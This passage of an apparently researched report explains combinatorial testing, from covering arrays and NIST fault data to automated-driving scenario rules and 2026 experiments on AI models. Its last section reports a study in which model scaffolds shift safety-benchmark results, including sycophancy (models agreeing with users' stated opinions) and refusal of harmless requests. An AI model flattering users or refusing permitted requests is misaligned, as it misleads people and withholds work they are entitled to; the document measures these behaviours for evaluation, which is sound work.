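Once this average falls below one, at least one set of N tests must cover every combination. That happens when N is about v^t × ln(M), or slightly less. M grows roughly as n^t, so ln(M) grows only as fast as ln(n). For triples, the calculation gives 52 tests for ten switches and 81 for 34.

Purpose-built algorithms do better than this. Kuhn reports that 34 switches have about 17 billion full combinations, but 33 tests cover every triple and 85 cover every group of four. Going from 10 switches to 34 multiplies the full combinations by about 17 million but adds only 20 to the number of tests needed to cover every triple.

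Covering larger groups of factors takes many more tests. In Kuhn's example, nine Android phone settings with three to five values each have 172,800 possible combinations.

| Combinations covered | Lower limit on tests | Tests in NIST's array | Share of all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 25 | 29 | 0.02% |
| Groups of three | 100 | 137 | 0.08% |
| Groups of four | 400 | 625 | 0.4% |
| Groups of five | 1,600 | 2,532 | 1.5% |
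| Groups of six | 6,400 | 9,168 | 5.3% |

In The Engineer's *NIST updates debugging software*, NIST's Raghu Kacker says that testing every combination of up to six variables "can be as good as exhaustive testing". Running 9,168 tests may be practical if the program can check its own results, but even 137 could be a lot of work if a person has to work out the correct answer to each one.

### Measuring tests that already exist

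Many organisations already have a large set of tests and want to know what it leaves out. They can measure its t-way coverage, the share of t-factor combinations that it includes. Kuhn (2023), in *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods*, gives an example with four on-off factors and four tests:

| Test | Factor a | Factor b | Factor c | Factor d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off | Off |
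| 2 | Off | On | On | Off |
| 3 | On | Off | Off | On |
| 4 | Off | On | On | On |

Four factors form six pairs with four value combinations each, or 24 in total. The tests include 19 of them, so their 2-way coverage is 79%. For instance, factors b and c have the same value in every test, so the case where they differ is untested. Two more tests, one with only a and b on and one with only a and c on, would cover all five missing combinations.

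Covering the last few percent of combinations often takes many of the tests. For 30 on-off factors, 33 tests cover every triple, but 18 of them cover about 95%. A tester with a tight budget could reasonably stop early, unless the missing 5% includes especially dangerous combinations.

Aviation software must meet a different kind of coverage requirement. DO-178C, RTCA's standard for airborne software, requires developers to derive tests from the software's requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests exercise. For software whose failure could be catastrophic, the measure is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For the decision "if A and B", three tests do this: both true, only A true, and only B true.

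The two measures reveal different gaps. Code coverage can show which instructions no test has reached, and tests that cover every pair of input values can still miss some instructions. But code coverage can't reveal a missing instruction. Suppose the ventilator's programmers had forgotten special handling for zero altitude with low flow. Tests could exercise every line and decision in the program without ever combining those two settings. A test set with full 2-way coverage would combine them, provided the testers had included both values.

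Tests that cover enough input combinations are also guaranteed to reach every branch. This holds when M + B is greater than 1, where M is the share of combinations the tests cover and B is the smallest share that would trigger any one branch. For example, tests that cover 80% of the combinations miss only 20%, so they can't miss a branch that 25% of the combinations would trigger.

### How well the arrays find faults

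In one trial that Kuhn describes, students at the University of Texas at Dallas retested four software packages from a subway control system. The company's 438 tests had found seven bugs in two months. The students' 296 combinatorial tests found 22 bugs in two weeks but missed one of the original seven. This is encouraging, but the testers differed as well as the method, so the students may have found more bugs partly because they thought more carefully about the inputs.

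NIST had a better basis for comparison when it tested a standard for web browsers, because it had already run all 36,626 combinations of the chosen values and found 72 failures. A set of 702 tests covering every pair of values found 27 of the 72, and 1,342 tests covering every triple also found 27. It took 1,818 tests, covering every group of four, to find them all. These numbers can't be compared directly with the percentages in the fault records, because one fault can cause many failures.

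In another experiment, NIST looked for settings that would make a simulated computer network lock up. The network had about 31 million possible configurations. The ranges in the table reflect runs with different amounts of network traffic.

| Combinations covered | Tests | Lock-ups found by the array | Average found by the same number of random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 28 | 0 | 0.25–0.75 |
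| Groups of three | 161 | 2–3 | 3 |
| Groups of four | 752 | 14 | 10–13 |

The array did better than random tests only when it covered groups of four. The same number of random tests already includes most of the smaller combinations by chance. An array's main advantage is that it is guaranteed to include every combination of the chosen size, which matters most when missing even one could be serious.

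Qin and colleagues studied whether coverage predicts how many faults a set of tests will find. They generated 295,624 test sets, each with 2 to 50 tests, for eight open-source programs. Of the measures they compared, coverage of value combinations predicted fault detection best, particularly for groups of three. On average it accounted for about 59% of the variation in fault detection (R² = 0.59). Coverage of pairs was less informative because many test sets quickly reached 100%, while few came close to covering all the larger groups.

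Individual programs can differ widely from the average. R² was about 0.95 in one scenario for the text-search program grep, but 0.04 or less in one for the compression program gzip. High coverage is therefore reasonable evidence of a good test set in general, but may be almost no evidence of one for a particular program.

The study's design probably makes coverage look more useful than it is. Larger test sets tend to cover more combinations and find more faults, so part of the correlation may be due to size alone. The researchers used artificial faults for five programs. The other three had real faults, but the researchers defined each fault by the value combinations that trigger it, which partly builds in a link between coverage and detection.

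### What an array can miss

The percentages make NIST's fault records look like stronger evidence than they are. Wallace and Kuhn could not count the conditions in 233 of the 342 recalls, and many of those reports described the cause only as "software error". Faults that need many conditions are harder to reproduce and explain, so they may be more common among the unclear reports. Even if the 109 clear reports are a fair sample, and none of them involved more than four conditions, such faults could still make up nearly 3% of the total. Kuhn calls the available data "certainly not conclusive" in *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*.

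The share of complex faults also depends on how long people have used the software. Tests and early users find the simple faults first, and programmers fix them. The remaining faults are more likely to appear only when several conditions occur together, so a mature product may need tests of larger combinations than a new one.

Combination testing can also miss faults when an input is continuous, because testers have to divide it into levels. The ventilator failed at flow rates below 2.2 litres a minute. If a tester had chosen 3, 6 and 10 litres a minute as the levels, an array could have covered every pair of levels and still missed the fault. Adding levels reduces this risk but requires more tests. Covering every pair takes at least nine tests when each factor has three levels, and at least 100 when each has ten.

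Some faults depend on an easily overlooked property of the input. One find-and-replace function had a memory error when the search text and the replacement text were both one character long. A tester who only thought to vary the words might never have tried this. Kuhn instead lists properties such as the length of the text and whether it contains spaces or quotation marks, then builds the array from those. His model has 2,592 combinations, and 19 tests cover every pair of values.

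An array never covers a factor that the testers left out. The pump fault could occur only after 31 days had passed, so tests run only on the day of installation would have missed it at any level of coverage. Qin and colleagues simulated missing factors by varying only 40%, 60% or 80% of the settings and leaving the rest at their defaults, but they excluded any fault that this made undetectable. Their results therefore show how well coverage predicts the detection of the remaining faults, but not how many faults a missing factor would hide.

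An ordinary array also doesn't cover order or timing. NIST developed a version that covers the order of events. Six events, such as connecting six devices, can happen in 720 orders. Ten tests are enough to cover every possible order of any three events, though other events may come between them. Covering both orders of every pair takes two tests, one in any order and the other in reverse. This kind of array could include low fuel flow followed by high flow, the order that mattered on British Airways Flight 38, but not the hours of low flow that let the ice build up. Kuhn lists timing as a remaining problem even for software that otherwise follows the pattern in the fault records.

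### Comparing training data with data in use

Code coverage works poorly for neural networks, the kind of program behind most modern AI. A neural network runs the same code on every input, and its behaviour depends mainly on numerical weights learned in training. A few inputs can therefore exercise all of the code without revealing much about how the network behaves, so Kuhn proposes measuring coverage of the data.

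If T is the set of value combinations in the training data and U is the set in the data the model meets in use, the share of combinations in use that the model has never seen is

|U \ T| / |U|

where U \ T means the combinations in U but not in T, and the vertical bars count them. The result depends on which data set is used for training, so swapping the two can change it.

Lanus, Freeman, Kuhn and Kacker tried this in 2021 on satellite images, some of which contained aeroplanes. They had 21,151 images from Southern California and 10,849 from Northern California. They described each image by 12 features and divided each feature's range into three equal parts. A model that detects aeroplanes had already given a puzzling result:

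| Training data | Data in use | Pairs in use missing from training | Drop in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern California | Northern California | 12% | Yes |
| Northern California | Southern California | 2% | No |

The model trained on the larger, southern data set had the problem, and the missing pairs may explain why. The northern data set had only about half as many images but contained nearly all of the pairs in the southern one. Someone who only counted the training images would have expected the opposite result.

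This is a single comparison, and the researchers used the measure to explain a drop they already knew about. Northern and Southern California could also differ in ways the 12 features don't capture. Kuhn says much more work is needed to understand how missing combinations relate to accuracy.

NIST and Virginia Tech are now extending the approach to AI systems. NIST's *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems CT4AIES* describes their project, which held its first workshop in September 2024 and offers training in CoDEX, a tool for exploring the coverage of data sets. One aim is to show whether test data adequately cover the conditions an AI system may encounter.

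Covering arrays will probably work less well for AI models than for ordinary software. In ordinary software, if a fault depends only on the values of two settings, any test that combines those values will trigger it. For an image model, "low light and rain" describes millions of different pictures, and the model may handle one correctly and fail on the next. So one test for each combination is too few, and so is one training example.

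The other reason is that ordinary faults may need few factors because programmers write branches with few variables. A neural network can combine thousands of input values in a single calculation, so there is no clear reason for the same limit to hold there. Kuhn lists as an open question whether failures of autonomous systems also involve only one to six factors. Arrays that cover pairs have done poorly on vision-language models, which process both images and text.

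## Automated driving: combining road, weather and traffic in test scenarios

Automated cars rely on neural networks to recognise their surroundings, and they meet more combinations of road, weather and traffic than a manufacturer can test before sale. Regulators therefore set some tests, require the manufacturer to argue that the car is safe in other conditions, and collect reports once it is on the road.

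### From operating conditions to scenarios

A manufacturer begins by stating the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the automated driving system should work. For a city shuttle, this might be certain streets in one district, by day or night, at up to 50 km/h and without snow. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the EU's rule for fully automated vehicles, lists conditions the system must recognise, including rain, snow, fog, light, lane markings and road type. At the limits of the domain, the system must bring the vehicle to a safe stop.

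Engineers turn the domain into scenarios by adding other road users and events, such as a cyclist crossing or a car braking ahead. They describe each scenario in words, then set ranges, and finally choose values:

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Words | A pedestrian crosses in front of the car on a wet night |
| Ranges | Car at 20–50 km/h, pedestrian at 3–8 km/h, 10–60 metres apart |
| Values | Car at 40 km/h, pedestrian at 5 km/h, 25 metres apart |

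*B.8 Workflows for safety engineers*, guidance from the vehicle-testing standards body ASAM, recommends checking whether a truck or motorcycle could cause the same outcome as the car in a scenario. Engineers also define the hazard in numbers, such as a gap of less than 1 metre to the vehicle ahead at more than 10 km/h.

Scenarios can come from expert analysis or from recorded driving. Under the EU regulation, the values in critical scenarios should not be limited to those already in databases. A dangerous combination may be missing from a database because it has not occurred yet or because nobody recorded it.

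### How quickly the combinations multiply

Suppose the shuttle's engineers consider seven factors with three values each:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Road layout | Straight, curve, junction |
| Light | Daylight, low sun, darkness |
| Weather | Dry, rain, fog |
| Other road user | Pedestrian, cyclist, car |
| View of that road user | Clear, partly blocked, blocked until the last moment |
| Shuttle's speed | 20, 35 or 50 km/h |
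| State of the shuttle | Normal, dirty camera, worn tyres |

These seven factors, with three values each, give 2,187 combinations. If the engineers also try ten values each for the other road user's speed, distance and start time, the total rises to about 2.2 million. At ten minutes each, track tests would take about 42 years, running day and night. A simulator that needed one second for each would take 25 days. A covering array could cover every pair of values from any two of the seven factors in about a dozen tests, but most pairs would appear only once or a few times.

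Excluding fog from the domain would remove a third of the combinations, but the shuttle would have to detect fog as it formed and stop safely. Similarly, an aircraft approved under the detect-and-exit option must detect large drops and leave the icing conditions. A narrower domain therefore needs fewer tests inside its limits, but safety depends more on the vehicle detecting when conditions are outside them.

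The state of the vehicle gets less attention than the weather in the EU tests. Testers use the recommended tyre pressure and any permitted load, and the manufacturer provides documents showing that the system works at all other loads. Testers also simulate a failure in an individual unit to check how the system responds. The regulation does not require a test with two faults at once.

### Triggering conditions and unknown hazards

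A car can cause a crash even if none of its parts has failed, for example because its camera can't distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers such hazards in ISO 21448. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* defines a triggering condition as a specific condition in a driving scenario that starts a system reaction which may lead to a hazardous event. Several triggering conditions can act together, so a low sun might be hazardous only if the lorry is white and stands across the road.

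The standard sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Engineers can deal with a known hazard by changing the design or narrowing the domain. They look for unknown hazards through analysis, simulation and long periods of driving, and each one they find becomes a known hazard. The aim is to show that the car is safe in the known scenarios and unlikely enough to meet an unknown, hazardous one.

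The Good–Turing estimate is one standard statistical way to judge how much remains unknown. Suppose test cars make 1,000 emergency stops, and 20 causes occur only once each. The estimated chance that the next emergency stop will have a new cause is 20/1,000, or 2%. The estimate applies only to driving in similar conditions, so tests in a dry city provide little evidence about a snowy one. It also does not measure how severe the new hazard would be.

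Finding triggering conditions still depends heavily on engineers' imagination. *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance* (Wan, 2025) states that no mature method exists for identifying them systematically. ISO 21448 allows for some going unidentified, with separate chapters on the remaining risk from unknown hazards and on monitoring vehicles in operation (ISO, 2022).

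### Disturbances to perception, traffic and control

ISO 34502 gives engineers a more structured way to search for critical scenarios on motorways and similar roads with restricted access (ISO, 2022). It groups the scenarios by the part of driving they disrupt. Glare or a faded lane marking can disrupt perception, a car cutting in is a traffic disturbance, and a gust of wind or a slippery patch can disrupt vehicle control.

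This approach can shorten the search because many kinds of weather affect a sensor in the same few physical ways. Rain, fog and dust can all scatter a laser beam, for example, so engineers can vary the amount of scattering instead of treating each separately. According to iTeh Standards, *ISO 34502:2022* also covers constrained-random testing, in which a computer draws random values within set limits.

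Engineers still need to test combinations after sorting disturbances into groups. If they list 20 disturbances in each of the three groups, they can test all 60 individually. But there are 1,200 ways to combine two disturbances from different groups, and 8,000 ways to combine one from each group, such as glare, a car cutting in and a slippery road.

The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* checks how well its traffic scenarios cover accidents recorded in Japan. This is a good way to find missing scenarios, but people were driving in most of those accidents, and an automated car can make mistakes that a person would not.

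### What the EU regulation fixes and what it leaves open

The EU regulation gives numerical limits for some emergencies. When another vehicle cuts in, the automated vehicle must avoid a collision if the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the difference in speed, is at least

v / (2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here v is the difference in speed and β is the vehicle's maximum deceleration, assumed to be 6 metres per second squared. The reaction time ρ is 0.1 seconds, and τ, the time the brakes need to reach full force, is 0.3 seconds. For a speed difference of 60 km/h, the limit is 1.64 seconds. The limit applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

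The vehicle must meet this limit in any weather. But if a slippery road halves its braking to 3 metres per second squared, the same formula gives about 3 seconds. On that road, a vehicle that started braking only when another vehicle cut in at the 1.64-second limit would hit it. The manufacturer would need to exclude such roads or make the vehicle react earlier. The limits for turning and crossing apply only on a dry, sound road surface, so the manufacturer has to justify its own values for rain.

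For pedestrians, the requirement depends on visibility. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid hitting a pedestrian in clear view who crosses at 5 km/h or less. If something blocks the view, the vehicle only has to reduce the speed of impact by at least 20 km/h.

The regulation also lists a minimum set of physical tests, such as following a vehicle, changing lanes and avoiding a stationary obstacle, where these are relevant to the vehicle's domain. The approval authority chooses combinations of speed, target, road curvature and other values. These combinations must together give "sufficient test coverage", but the regulation doesn't define a numerical threshold. For untested conditions, the manufacturer must satisfy the authority that the vehicle stays safe.

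Each kind of evidence has a different role:

| Evidence | What it contributes | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Many combinations, including dangerous ones | Must match physical results and cannot replace the required tests |
| Track tests | Emergencies under controlled conditions | Few combinations |
| Road tests | Junctions, traffic rules and road works | Testers cannot control the traffic |
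| Audit | A check on how the manufacturer finds and fixes hazards | Does not measure how the vehicle drives |
| In-service reports | Collisions and newly discovered scenarios | Arrive after the vehicle is on the road |

The European Commission suggests a target of no more than one death per 10 million hours of operation. To show with 95% confidence that it meets this target from driving alone, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles driving ten hours a day would take five and a half years to reach that total. Approval before sale therefore has to rest mainly on the manufacturer's argument and simulations, and the quality of both depends on how well the scenarios are chosen.

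### The new UN rules

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping on motorways and requires a driver who is ready to take back control. The EU regulation takes its limits for lane changes and for pedestrians on motorways from Regulation 157. In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two broader sets of rules for automated driving: a UN Regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and a Global Technical Regulation that also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

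According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), both rely more on a safety case, in-service monitoring and audits of safety management than on strict tests with pass marks. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. Manufacturers must still support the safety case with simulation, track tests and driving on real roads.

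The definition of "road user" can change which scenarios a manufacturer has to consider. During the drafting, the organisation Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users. The draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, but some experts asked whether the wider definition would require cars to respond to insects. The working party postponed the decision.

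As of October 2026, the legal position is as follows:

| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | In force |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force, with amendments from March 2026 |
| UN Regulation on automated driving (number 185 in the final draft) | Adopted in June 2026, expected to take effect in January 2027 |
| UN Global Technical Regulation | Adopted in June 2026, but each country must put it into its own law |

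The January date comes from a UN official quoted by CTV News. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a much earlier date, about a month after adoption. January is more plausible for the UN Regulation because countries normally have six months to object.

### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise. The taxi ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her 20 feet (6 metres) and causing severe injuries.

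Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent found that the taxi had correctly detected and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car before the impact. Several conditions then combined:

| Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The other car threw the pedestrian into the taxi's path | The taxi hit her |
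| Most of her body was outside the view of the lidar, a laser sensor | The software failed to locate her |
| The software classified a frontal impact as a side collision | The taxi pulled over instead of staying where it was |
| The software had the taxi's position wrong | It did not register that the taxi was already in the kerb lane |

Carrier Management (2024) reports that Exponent concluded the taxi could not have predicted the first accident, but could have made an emergency stop after hitting the pedestrian. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that her feet and lower legs stayed visible to a side camera until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not identify or track her as a person. Exponent found no fault in the sensors or maintenance, so this was the kind of failure that ISO 21448 covers.

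Cruise commissioned this investigation, and Koopman (2024), who analysed the accident, notes that the public version is redacted. The account is still very unfavourable to Cruise's software, which makes it more credible than one that cleared the company.

Few engineers would have included a test scenario in which a pedestrian is thrown from the next lane and then hidden beneath the car. But they could have placed a dummy under a stationary car, simulated different impacts and checked whether the car moved, all without predicting how a person might get there. Engineers could likewise have tested the ATR 72 with an artificial ridge of ice on its wing, without predicting how the ice would form.

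The tests in the EU regulation might not have exposed the problem, because they focus on avoiding collisions. After an accident, the system must aim to stop and then reach a safe state, meaning a standstill "in the safest possible place". A manufacturer could reasonably read this as a reason to pull over. The regulation also requires checks before the vehicle resumes normal driving, but software that had misread the collision might pass its own checks.

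In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles so that they would stay where they were after a collision like this one. California had already suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise did not disclose in early accounts to some regulators that the taxi had dragged the pedestrian, and Cruise says the state based the suspension partly on that omission. According to Smith (2024), Cruise did mention the dragging in a later report to NHTSA.

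### Tesla's system in poor visibility

NHTSA is investigating another combination in Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which requires human supervision. In October 2024, the regulator opened an inquiry into how the system performs in poor visibility, after four crashes that companies must report under a standing order. Electrek reports that one of the crashes killed a pedestrian. Tesla North's *NHTSA Probes Tesla FSD Performance in Glare and Low Visibility* (2026) lists sun glare, fog and airborne dust among the visibility conditions under investigation.

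Poor visibility is most dangerous here if the system does not detect that its cameras can no longer see the road, because a driver who trusts the system and gets no warning may not be able to take over in time. NHTSA is examining whether the system detects the problem and alerts the driver early enough.

In March 2026, NHTSA moved the inquiry to a more detailed stage, covering about 3.2 million vehicles. It had linked nine crashes to the problem and was examining six more incidents. Tesla had updated the software, but CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* reports that the update might have prevented only three of the nine crashes. The investigation was still open in July, when NHTSA requested more data from Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), so it had not yet concluded that the system was defective.

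Judging from nine crashes how dangerous the system is in glare or fog requires knowing how many hours it drives in those conditions. An overall crash rate would not be enough either, because if fog makes up 1% of driving and multiplies the crash rate by 50, the overall rate rises by only about half. The EU regulation requires yearly reports with figures per hour or kilometre, but not separate rates for each kind of weather.

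### Whether monitoring can replace missing scenarios

In-service monitoring can find combinations that nobody listed, because a large fleet encounters far more of them than any test programme covers. Software updates can also fix every vehicle quickly. Cruise issued its recall about five weeks after the collision.

The objection is that the public bears the risk while the manufacturer learns. Unlike a passenger, who can choose whether to take a driverless taxi, the pedestrian in San Francisco had no choice about sharing the road with one. Monitoring also relies on the manufacturer to report honestly, and Cruise's early accounts show how that can fail.

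Defenders of monitoring can reply that human drivers also endanger pedestrians, so an automated car that causes less harm overall should be allowed on the road. The EU regulation requires manufacturers to show that the risk is no higher than with human drivers, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. This answers much of the objection, but manufacturers can make the scenario-level comparison only for scenarios they have identified.

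The size of the fleet also affects how many people a hidden hazard can harm. Suppose a dangerous combination occurs once in 5 million hours of driving, each car drives ten hours a day, and a fix takes two months:

| Cars in the fleet | Average wait for the first event | Further events expected during the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 9 years | 0.02 |
| 1,500 | 11 months | 0.2 |
| 150,000 | 3 days | 18 |

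The first event may injure someone whatever the size of the fleet, but a small fleet makes further injuries during the repair much less likely. The regulator can also prevent them by grounding the fleet, if it learns what happened in time. If manufacturers report near misses as well as collisions, they may find some hazards before anyone is hurt. Monitoring is therefore a reasonable way to deal with rare combinations while a fleet is small, but it doesn't justify skipping a simple test such as putting a dummy under a car.

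The EU caps registrations of each type of fully automated vehicle at 1,500 a year to limit exposure. With *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), the European Commission prepares to lift this cap, starting with vehicles that park themselves. These vehicles may drive at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid hitting anything in their path. If the car park has a curved ramp, one of the fixed tests places a dummy the size of the smallest person the system can detect behind the curve, so that the curve and the ramp both restrict the view.

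## AI models: experiments that vary several conditions at once

A car maker can test only a few combinations of weather, traffic and speed on a track. Asking an AI model a question costs much less than a track test, so researchers can run every combination of a chosen set of conditions and see which failures a smaller set of tests would have missed. Several groups published such experiments in 2026, varying the quality of the input, the wording of the instructions and the software around the model.

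### Changing the picture and the question together

*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) tested four models that answer questions about pictures. It applied five kinds of change to the picture (blur, noise, JPEG compression, brightness and contrast) and five to the question (typing errors, letters replaced by neighbouring keys, misread characters such as "3" for "e", spacing and punctuation, and capital letters). Each change came in four strengths, which gave 20 image changes, 20 text changes and 400 combinations of the two. Including the original, each of 1,500 questions had 441 versions, and the four models gave about 2.6 million responses in total.

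A joint failure occurs when the model answers correctly with no change, with the image change alone and with the text change alone, but wrongly with both. For example, the model BLIP-2 correctly answered that a mouse pad was on the left when the picture was lightly compressed, and again when the question contained "sode" instead of "side". With both changes, it answered that the mouse pad was in the middle.

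The last two columns of the table cover only the questions that passed all 40 single-change tests:

| Model | Correct with no change | Questions that passed all 40 single-change tests | Share of these that failed some joint condition | Share of their joint records that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 41% | 145 | 61% | 1.05% |
| LLaVA | 69% | 550 | 21% | 0.30% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 71% | 540 | 29% | 0.51% |
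| Qwen3-VL | 76% | 658 | 26% | 0.42% |

The last two columns describe the same failures but divide them by different totals. Qwen2.5-VL answered 540 questions under each of 400 joint conditions, giving 216,000 records. Of these, 1,111 (0.51%) failed. The failures came from 155 questions, or 29% of the 540. On average, each affected question failed under about seven of the 400 conditions.

The share of records that failed is weak evidence of the share of questions affected. All 1,111 failures could have come from three questions, or they could have been spread across all 540. If they had been distributed randomly among the records, about 87% of the questions would have had at least one, but the actual failures were much more concentrated.

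The relevant percentage depends on how people use the model. If each request arrives once, under a randomly chosen joint condition, about one in 195 will fail. If many people ask the same question with different cameras and typing errors, the 29% is more relevant, because some of them will get a wrong answer. That share is lower when the experiment includes fewer conditions, averaging 16% with only three kinds of image change and three kinds of text change.

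The single-change tests were useful on their own. Qwen2.5-VL answered about 1,070 of the unchanged questions correctly, but it got roughly half of those wrong in at least one of the 40 single-change tests. An engineer with a small budget should still start with single-change tests.

### What a passed test set leaves behind

Twenty-five of the joint conditions are corner tests, with both changes at full strength. Qwen2.5-VL passed all 25 on 448 of the 540 questions, but it failed 63 of those 448 under some weaker combination. Wan and Wang call this share the residual failure of the test set. It was 14% for Qwen2.5-VL and 11% for Qwen3-VL. Testing every combination in which the two changes have equal strength takes 100 tests, and it still left a residual failure of 8% for Qwen2.5-VL and 7% for Qwen3-VL.

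Corner tests are enough if failures only become more likely as each change gets stronger. In this experiment, a stronger setting was not always a stronger version of the same change. The text edits at each strength could fall on different letters, and a picture could be brighter at one strength and darker at the next. Many of the missed failures were one step from a corner. For Qwen2.5-VL, combining the strongest image changes with the second-strongest text changes exposed more than half of the questions that the corners had missed. Which letters changed may therefore have mattered as much as how many, but the experiment varied both together and can't separate their effects. On British Airways Flight 38, by contrast, a milder condition was more dangerous for a physical reason, because ice sticks less readily in the coldest fuel.

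An engineer who can afford only 25 joint tests per question has to decide which to run first. Wan and Wang compared several orders by the share of affected questions that each would find:

| Order of tests | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering array | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest first | 65% | 68% |
| Learned from the three other models | 80% | 80% |
| Learned from the same model | 81% | 81% |

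The learned orders start with the combinations that caused the most failures in earlier results, which always came from different pictures than those in the comparison. These orders help most when very few tests can be run. Within ten tests, the order learned from other models found about 70% of the affected questions, compared with about 30% for the strongest-first order.

Each covering array had four factors, the kind and strength of each of the two changes, and covered every pair of values in 25 tests. Wan and Wang built 64 of these arrays, and even the best did worse than strongest-first. For both Qwen models, the riskiest pairing was blur with neighbouring-key errors, but it caused a failure in only 4.0% and 2.4% of the cases where the model had passed each change separately. Covering such a pair once on each question will therefore usually find no failure.

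The same data show that replacing a model with a newer one can introduce new failures. For 385 questions, Qwen2.5-VL passed all 441 versions. Qwen3-VL is more accurate on average, but it failed at least one version of 78 of those questions (20%). A similarity argument like the one Boeing used for much of the 777's fuel system would be weak evidence here, even between two models from the same family.

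### How reliable the failures are

Small computational differences can change a model's answer to an identical input, so some joint failures could have happened by chance. Wan and Wang reran every joint failure of the two Qwen models, and about 90% failed again. They also reran an equal number of records that had passed, and fewer than 1% failed. For Qwen2.5-VL, 151 of the 155 affected questions still failed under at least one condition.

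Grading is another source of error. A simple program accepted exact matches, and a small AI model from the Qwen family graded the other answers. Wan and Wang reviewed 71 failures from questions that had failed only once, where one grading mistake would change the count, and upheld 57 (80%). If a fifth of these single failures were grading mistakes, the share of affected questions for Qwen2.5-VL would fall only from about 29% to 27%.

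How far the results apply elsewhere is less clear. The four models are much smaller than the leading commercial systems, with between 2.7 and 8 billion parameters (the numerical weights set in training). The experiment also measured correct answers rather than harmful behaviour. It is good evidence that passing a test set can hide failures, but it does not estimate how often a leading model becomes unsafe under combined conditions.

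### Safety scores inside a scaffold

Many developers put a model inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools, memory, instructions and repeated steps. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested the February 2026 versions of six leading models on the same questions in four set-ups. The first was a direct question. In the second, called ReAct, the model could reason in steps and use simple tools. In the third, the model drafted an answer, a second copy criticised it and the first could revise it. The fourth, called map-reduce, split the question into parts, gave each part to a separate copy of the model and combined their answers.

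The questions came from four sets of safety tests, or benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA for common misconceptions. A third set tests sycophancy, which here means agreeing with whatever opinion the user has expressed. XSTest and OR-Bench together test whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. After exclusions, Gringras had 60,112 scored responses. The table shows how each scaffold changed the share of safe responses, in percentage points, compared with direct questions:

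| Benchmark | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 0 | −8 | −8 |
| TruthfulQA | +1 | +4 | −19 |
| Sycophancy | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5 | 0 | +7 |
| All four pooled | −1 | −1 | −7 |

The critic made almost no difference to the pooled score, although it made results substantially worse on BBQ and somewhat better on TruthfulQA. Map-reduce had zero overall effect on sycophancy, but the differences between models were even larger. Claude Opus 4.6's rate of non-sycophantic answers fell from 49.0% when asked directly to 32.2% under map-reduce, while Llama 4's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%.

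The largest gap between the best and worst set-ups for any one model and benchmark was 47.5 points, for DeepSeek V3.2 on TruthfulQA. Compared with its direct score, the model scored 9.7 points higher with the critic and 37.8 points lower with map-reduce.

### Why a small share of variance can matter

Gringras also calculated how much of the variation between responses each factor accounts for:

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
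|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1% |
| Model and benchmark interacting | 1.9% |
| Model | 1.5% |
| Scaffold and benchmark interacting | 1.5% |
| Model and scaffold interacting | 0.5% |
| Scaffold | 0.5% |
| Everything else | 77.6% |

The last row includes interactions between all three factors, which account for about 0.8%. The shares do not add up to exactly 100% because some combinations of model and benchmark lack data.

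A serious effect can account for a share of the variance as small as the scaffold's 0.5%. Each response is either safe or unsafe, and about 74% are safe, so the total variance is 0.74 × 0.26, or about 0.19. The four set-ups had average scores of 75.9%, 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6%. The variance between those averages is about 0.0009, or roughly 0.5% of the total. Yet map-reduce produced one extra unsafe response for every 14 questions. The benchmark's share is much larger mainly because some benchmarks are harder than others. When asked directly, models gave safe answers 91% of the time on BBQ but only 34% of the time on sycophancy.

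To judge whether a single average score is useful, Gringras estimated how much of the difference between models' averages would persist with other benchmarks and scaffolds. The estimate was 0.25 on a scale from 0 (none of it) to 1 (all of it), with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.88. The analysis used only five models, so it can't show that an average score is worthless, but an average this uncertain is a poor basis for deciding whether to release a model.

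### How much of the effect comes from the test itself

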